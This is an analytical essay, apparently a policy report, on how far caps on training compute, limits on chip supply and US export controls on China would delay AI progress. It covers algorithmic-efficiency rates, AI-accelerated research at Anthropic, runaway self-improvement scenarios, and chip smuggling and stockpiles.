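Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic research and that labour does not. This is a strong assumption, since people have to come up with the ideas that experiments test. They also tried a version in which labour makes up about two thirds of the input to research and compute one third. Halving compute growth then slowed the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The result barely changed because bigger training runs still depended entirely on compute, and because OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, much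 more slowly than its compute.

That calculation treats labour as human, but AI now does part of the work. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. Its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

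Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong reason to give them more compute too. Some of the progress that seems to come from AI would then come from the extra experiments, and limiting research compute would slow progress more than METR's estimate suggests. A limit would also reduce the supply of AI labour, because AI researchers, unlike human ones, need chips to run on.

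### Why the acceleration matters

The relation between compute and time horizon may have changed since Whitfill and colleagues measured it. In their data, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate. If that were still true, a time horizon growing tenfold a year would require research compute to grow about tenfold a year too, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

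One possibility is that each increase in compute now adds more to the horizon than before. Halving compute growth would then still halve the rate of progress, and the delay would still be 22 months. Another is that compute growth alone may still double the horizon every seven months, while the rest of the progress comes from something else, such as AI assistance or a change in training methods. Halving compute growth would then slow only the part that comes from compute. The doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 4.8, and the 2,000-hour horizon would arrive after 30 months, a delay of eight months.

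Nobody has yet published evidence that settles which is closer to the truth, but there are some clues. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check the answers, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. If laboratories sped up progress by moving compute into this kind of training, that effect should fade once they have little more to move, and progress would again depend more on the growth of compute.

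Errors in METR's measurements are a less likely explanation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that large would move the date when the trend reaches 2,000 hours by about four months.

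A bigger worry is whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the old trend a less reliable guide to how much compute longer horizons need. It does not explain the recent acceleration, because the leading models had already passed that range by early 2025.

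### If AI can improve without more chips

The equations also exclude a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model would apply only until such a process began.

Runaway progress may begin soon. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) forecast that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even if compute growth halved immediately, the horizon would still reach about 100 hours by the end of 2027 on METR's trend, instead of about 350. The slower compute growth might delay the start of runaway progress by some months. A limit on building new factories would take effect too late to help.

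### Time horizon as a stand-in for AGI

A 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks is not AGI. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, and METR compares the AI with people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. METR (2026) gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to use a computer by looking at the screen. For the November update, METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

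Real jobs may be further from automation than the headline figures imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also found that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast.

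If AGI needs a 2,000-hour horizon in the kinds of work where AI's horizon is now 40 times shorter than in software, the horizon must double about 5.3 more times than it would for software alone. At METR's pace, AGI would then arrive 19 months after AI reaches 2,000 hours in software. Halving compute growth would delay it by about 41 months instead of 22, provided that compute matters as much for this work as it does in the model. If Naam is right that progress in real work is also slower, the delay would be even longer. The same chip limit therefore gains less time the closer AGI is, and would gain the least if AGI is as close as Lifland and colleagues believe.

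## How better algorithms weaken a chip limit

A chip limit holds back an AI ability only until researchers learn to produce it with less computing power. Published estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A cap that allowed a hundredth of the computing power an ability needs would hold it back for about four years at the slowest rate and a little over one year at the fastest.

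A huge saving in computing came in 2017 and 2018, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, when developers of language models replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer. In 2022 they corrected a long-standing mistake of building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Better data has also helped, as has software that keeps chips busier.

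### How fast the requirement falls

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about three each year. This is still the standard figure, but *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that it covers only 2012 to 2023. It also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a great deal from later stages, above all from reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model's good attempts at tasks.

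*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) captures those later gains because it works from test scores. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so it uses a statistical model to put AI models and tests on one scale and compare models that never took the same test. The researchers then worked out how much of the improvement in leading models came from extra training compute and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI, the result is that the training compute needed for the same ability falls about sixfold each year.

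MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up once somebody has shown that an ability is possible. For each of twelve scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it tracked the least compute used to train any model that had reached that score, and fitted a line to the decline between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the paper's title.

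The results vary widely from score to score. The compute needed fell about 30,000-fold a year for a score of 45 but twofold for a score of 50, a figure based on only two models. Some of the starting points were inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, which are easy to improve on. Without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, the average drops from 57 to 44, though the median stays at 16.

Other problems with the estimate are harder to correct. Newer models may be better prepared for the tests in the index. Many learn from the output of a larger model, a technique called distillation, but their training totals leave out the computation used to train the larger model. Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which moves some computation from training to inference. MIRI itself expected a twentyfold decline over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to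 200. Both lower estimates fall inside that interval.

The relevant figure depends on who is under the cap. If one country cannot buy chips while its rivals advance, it can copy their published methods and distil their models, so the catch-up rate is probably the better guide. Under an effective worldwide cap, there would be no larger model to copy, so a figure nearer three- to sixfold seems more plausible for abilities that no AI has yet, at least if humans do most of the research.

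### How long a cap would hold

Suppose that a cap allows N times less compute than an ability needs today and that the requirement falls by a factor of a each year. The ability fits under the cap after

ln(N) ÷ ln(a) years.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Cap 10 times too low | Cap 100 times too low | Cap 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
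| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At a given rate of algorithmic progress, making the cap ten times stricter always adds the same delay. This is about two years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and less than seven months if they become sixty times as efficient. A government therefore cannot gain decades of delay by setting one very strict cap.

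The government could instead keep lowering the cap, but after five years it would be regulating individual computers. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP over that time. One H100 running at 30 percent of its ordinary rate could do that much work in about five months. If they improved sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the same chip could do in five days.

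### Leading models below the legal threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, including models that set new records. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

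Kaplan's figures also show that an estimate based on pretraining misses some gains in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these, but it uses compute too, so the gains are not all due to better algorithms. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

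Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, therefore concluded that a rule with the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's executive order would have missed most of the year's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expected to affect it more than most of its competitors. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

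backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of these plans would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If leading models need so little compute, dangerous training could soon fit on clusters that nobody watches. A reply in the same thread noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

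These efficiency gains weaken caps on training runs more than they weaken limits on chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still occupy ten thousand H100s for about a year. The figures also exclude the experiments through which Anthropic learned to train so efficiently. Kaplan still regarded compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If that is right, a chip shortage should slow algorithmic progress as well.

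### Whether scarce chips slow the search for better methods

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute individual discoveries had taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including those carried over from earlier models in each line. He chose these two because they were among the best open models when released and their developers had described the training in detail.

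For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100 running at 30 percent of its ordinary rate could repeat them in about a day and a half.

A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Several of these were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a large model to check that the result was as good. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

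Barnett then checked which innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. About half would have been possible with only eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he doubted that American export controls would slow it much in rival countries.

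However, developing new algorithms is taking more compute. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and the combined speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Chip performance for the same money improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per project, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ run above, would then rule out about half of the new methods that need substantial experiments.

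Barnett's method misses a good deal of compute. Researchers rarely report the failed experiments that came before a success, and others often use far more compute later to check that a method works in a large model. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and whatever closed laboratories such as OpenAI discovered and kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap they could test ideas in smaller models, stop unpromising experiments sooner, or look for methods that suit scarce hardware.

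"Half the innovations" does not mean half the progress, for two further reasons. First, Barnett counts a minor refinement and the Transformer equally. Second, his caps apply to each researcher or company separately, so a thousand teams could each have eight H100s, whereas a limit on the world's supply of chips would also reduce the total number of experiments. That total includes failed experiments, which are unavoidable because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work.

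The main counterargument is that researchers recognise good methods because they have enough hardware to try them at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models, but finds that some methods of this kind bring little benefit in small experiments or make the model worse. A researcher with eight chips might test such a method, see no improvement and abandon it. Barnett's total for the original paper would not show how much compute it took to learn that the idea was important.

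DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that better algorithms can weaken a chip limit, but also that a limit may slow the development of those algorithms. DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips, yet its final training run took only 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. That is about two months on 2,000 chips. But DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for the model. It borrowed the other 12, often from researchers with more hardware. A limit on one country does not prevent this borrowing, but a worldwide limit would leave everyone with fewer innovations to borrow.

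In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) tries to estimate how much progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. When the company tries them at the first year's scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

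Under the cap formula, that difference would make a hundredfold cap last 5 years instead of 3.8. Davidson considers the correction small for his own question, whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed stock of chips. But the extra 14 months would be useful to a policy that aims to gain a few years.

### When AI does the research

AI could make up for scarce chips by doing more of the research. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR, and that AI companies give it access to their models but do not pay for its work.

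Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters for chip policy because a shortage of compute is the most likely bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

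In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's models may have jumped in late 2025 because the company adopted a kind of training that OpenAI was already using. OpenAI's models had a similar jump in 2024, when they began to improve about twice as fast after the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were then too weak to have been the cause. METR partly allows for this, since it thinks that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, but it claims that AI now sustains the faster pace.

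Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

If METR is right, AI must be multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that a model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their own work must speed up even more. Cotra roughly estimates that each researcher must get ten days' work done in a day.

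A formula that Tadepalli uses, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes the trade-off explicit:

S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

S is the pace of software progress, L is research labour by people and AI together, and C is research compute. The exponents weight the two inputs roughly equally. If labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. If the government also removes nine tenths of the research compute, progress is still about 1.3 times as fast as at the start. AI labour could therefore cancel a very severe limit if the company still had enough chips to run its AI researchers.

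The formula may be too optimistic, because it allows labour to replace compute without end. A more general formula that economists use is

S = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes much like Tadepalli's. If ρ is below zero, progress has a ceiling however much labour a company adds. With compute fixed, the ceiling is twice the original pace when ρ is −1 and 32 times when ρ is −0.2. So the disagreement over whether compute will hold back AI researchers is largely a disagreement about ρ.

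Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's finding of a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, such as those some economists hold. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. If Anthropic also expanded its research compute, as Tadepalli suspects, the extra labour alone produced less than a twofold speed-up.

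Even without a hard ceiling, new ideas get harder to find. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, analyses this with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 2, doubling research inputs makes the algorithms four times as efficient. The same chips can then run about four times as much AI labour, which produces an even larger improvement in the next round. If r is one half, doubling the inputs makes the algorithms only 1.4 times as efficient, and each round brings a smaller improvement than the last. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. In Davidson's illustration, the runaway cases take off five to eight months after AI takes over the research.

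If r is above 1, halting chip production after that point would be too late to prevent runaway progress, though an earlier limit would leave AI researchers with fewer chips to start with.

AI research could also shorten the life of a cap well before that. If algorithms now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as when Ho and colleagues measured them, a hundredfold cap that would have held for 4.2 years would hold for 17 to 20 months. Applying the same speedup to Epoch AI's sixfold rate gives ten to twelve months. These figures assume that the whole field reaches Anthropic's pace and that the cap does not slow it, so they are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

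### Whether AGI could run on an ordinary computer

If the computation needed to train an AGI kept falling for long enough, anyone with a gaming computer could train one, and controlling chips would become pointless. Suppose such a computer sustains 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a tenth of the realistic rate for an H100. In a year it would do about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The gap would close in ten and a half years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and in less than three years if they became sixty times as efficient each year. It would take longer in both cases if AGI needs more than 10²⁶ FLOP to begin with, which it may.

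People who expect better algorithms to weaken a chip limit can point to the human brain, which learns and thinks on about 20 watts. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, though he was very uncertain. Over 30 years, that adds up to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Small models have also improved a lot. In July 2025 EXAONE 4.0, a model small enough to run on a laptop, reached a 405-billion-parameter Meta model's score from a year earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, with only 1.2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

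Sceptics can reply that a test score leaves out much of what the larger model knows, and that small models often learn from big ones, which somebody must train first. Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it. Past progress in algorithms is also a poor guide to progress on a home computer. Developers could correct the mistake about model size only once, and the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with compute, so it would be smallest at that scale.

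The brain comparison supports a less extreme worry, that a chip limit would probably fail first against small data centres. If training a model that learned as efficiently as a person took 10²⁴ FLOP, a gaming computer would need about a thousand years to do it, but a hundred H100s would need about 13 months. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters of a hundred chips long before they had to worry about people's homes. By the same figures, someone who only ran a stolen copy of the model could get a day of human thinking from a gaming computer in about a month, or from four H100s in less than a day.

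## US chip controls on China: what they have delayed

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are the main real-world test of delaying AI by denying access to chips. They aim to slow China relative to the United States and do not limit how fast American companies can go. China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the chips it makes itself are slower and scarcer than Nvidia's. But the best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, and nobody knows how much of that gap the controls caused.

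### How the limit moved

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, set the first limits on 7 October 2022. The limits used a score equal to a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most common AI chip, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992. The newer H100 scored about 15,800.

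Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips but did AI calculations as fast as the originals. On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test, so that any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, and set lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. The H20 is poor at training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it useful for running trained models.

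The Trump administration started requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales. It reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory.

| Period | Best Nvidia AI chip that China could buy legally | Score |
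|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 5,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,800 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,400 |
| April to July 2025 | None of these | – |
| From July 2025 | H20, with a licence | 2,400 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,800 |

The strict version of the policy lasted a little over two years. Chinese companies could legally buy chips as fast as the H100 until late 2023, and they can now apply to buy them again.

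The H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS used to refuse by default, but it now decides case by case on chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth (Federal Register, 2026). The seller must certify that it has enough of the chip for American customers and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. These conditions protect American supply and would not delay the leading American developers.

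The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls beyond chip sales by adding restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, letting close allies buy chips freely and limiting how many most other countries could buy. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

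Some in Congress want tighter controls. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would let Congress block chip exports and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). Blackwell is the generation after the H200 and is more than twice as fast.

### The 879,000 approved chips

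The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved the sale of more than 879,000 advanced AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast made the licence records public on 19 November 2026. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover both Nvidia and AMD chips. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

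The entries in the US approval records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and do not confirm that any of the chips reached China. Beijing has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, so some of the approved orders may never go ahead.

If all 879,000 chips were H200s and all arrived, they would add almost 0.9 million H100-equivalents to China's stock. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this stock was about 2 million at the end of 2025, so it would grow by more than 40 percent. But buyers worldwide are on course to add roughly 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the deliveries would raise China's share of the world total by less than two percentage points.

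### The November 2026 rule and TSMC

BIS tightened the controls again on the day Mast released the records. Its new rule restricts what foreign factories may make for Chinese chip designers and what foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies.

TSMC cannot always tell what its customers' designs are for. In late 2024, TSMC-made processors were found in products from Huawei, which American rules barred from using TSMC. BIS closed this gap in an earlier rule with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless BIS had approved its designer or the foundry could show otherwise. The presumption matters because, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, chips for data centres need licences in many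 cases where other chips do not.

Advanced chips that TSMC makes for Chinese customers covered by a new rule now need an American export licence unless an exception applies. Until November, TSMC could show that a chip did not need one by checking the design's computing power and other technical characteristics. It can no longer do so for these customers, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The US government's list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwanese companies, but none from mainland China.

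The rule covers 16- and 14-nanometre chips and anything more advanced. TSMC began mass-producing 16-nanometre chips about a decade ago, and most leading AI chips use 7-nanometre processes or smaller. TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtain licences. It will generally still make 28- and 40-nanometre chips for them if they use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. It will also look more closely at who owns its customers and where the finished chips go.

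Some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the US export rule took effect, a source told Reuters. Losing access could hurt them badly because China's own factories struggle to make enough chips of that generation. But the rule also puts chips for ordinary products at risk, including those for smartphones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*).

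### Computing rented abroad

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent time on one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it would regulate remote access more like physical shipments.

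A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined computing score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. That is far below the 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs that Barnett considers necessary to train a leading model. Running at 30 percent of their ordinary rate, 760 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ would take 14 years. The limit hinders training of the best models but still allows many small experiments.

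Data centres that already provide more than this have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but it exempts many American-owned operations.

The amount of computing that Chinese companies rent abroad is hard to measure, partly because a data centre's customers can change from month to month. Counts of chips located in China leave out these rented chips, so comparisons of national chip stocks up to 2026 understate the computing Chinese developers could use.

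### Smuggling

Estimates of the number of AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. If that figure leaves out all the smuggled chips, China had between 2.3 and 3.6 million, or about 11 to 18 percent of the world total.

A newer estimate falls in the upper half of the range, though it covers an extra year. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about 1.1 million H100s, or the computing power of even more H100s if many of the chips are newer. The paper also uses public trade statistics to estimate the value for 2026 at $11 billion or more, which would be about 220,000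 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server.

These figures are rough. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, and the researchers infer from high average prices that many of the machines contain AI chips. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells data on chip supply and benefits when the subject attracts attention. Their estimate is still far above what prosecutors have caught. One network that the US Justice Department broke up in late 2025 had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026), which is about 1.5 percent of $11 billion.

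Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had not previously acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

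Much of the Senate Banking Committee hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that the company was investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is also investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and, in her opening statement, asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

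Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, has punished diversion lightly. It put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. But in June 2026 exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan. Under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act, an exporter who ships controlled goods without a permit to a destination outside the most restricted group faces a fine of at most NT$3 million (roughly $100,000) and may temporarily lose the right to trade. The maximum fine is about a quarter of the price of one AI server, so losing trading rights is the more serious threat to a large exporter.

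### China's own chips and its stockpiles

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its main model of 2025, the Ascend 910C, is roughly three quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. According to Huawei's published plans, its next chip, the Ascend 950, will have about half the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, which uses more electricity for the same work. This is less of a handicap in China than it would be in the United States because China has plenty of electricity.

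For China, making enough AI chips is a bigger problem than making fast ones. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6 percent of the world's 2025 total, which implies several times as many. Stockpiled parts may explain some of the difference.

Those stockpiles were large. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC and about 13 million stacks of HBM, most of it from South Korea. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two dies and eight stacks of HBM. The dies would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If the estimate is right, much of China's apparent chip production in 2025 was assembly of foreign parts.

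Once the stockpiles run out, Huawei needs Chinese replacements for both the processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC makes the processors without EUV machines, which the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell to China. SMIC has to expose the finest layers several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has been trying to catch up in HBM.

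Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. That would be enough for 800,000 chips like the 910C, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents. BIS approved more computing power than that for China in six months, if the chips it approved were mostly H200s. The rows below overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

| Chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
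|---|---|
| China's stock at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2 million |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 0.29–1.6 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China by late 2026 (Nanos and colleagues) | 1.1 million or more |
| Huawei chips possible with stockpiled TSMC dies | 1.1 million |
| Approved for sale, December 2025 to May 2026 | 0.9 million, if all are H200s |
| Huawei's planned output for 2026 | up to 0.6 million |

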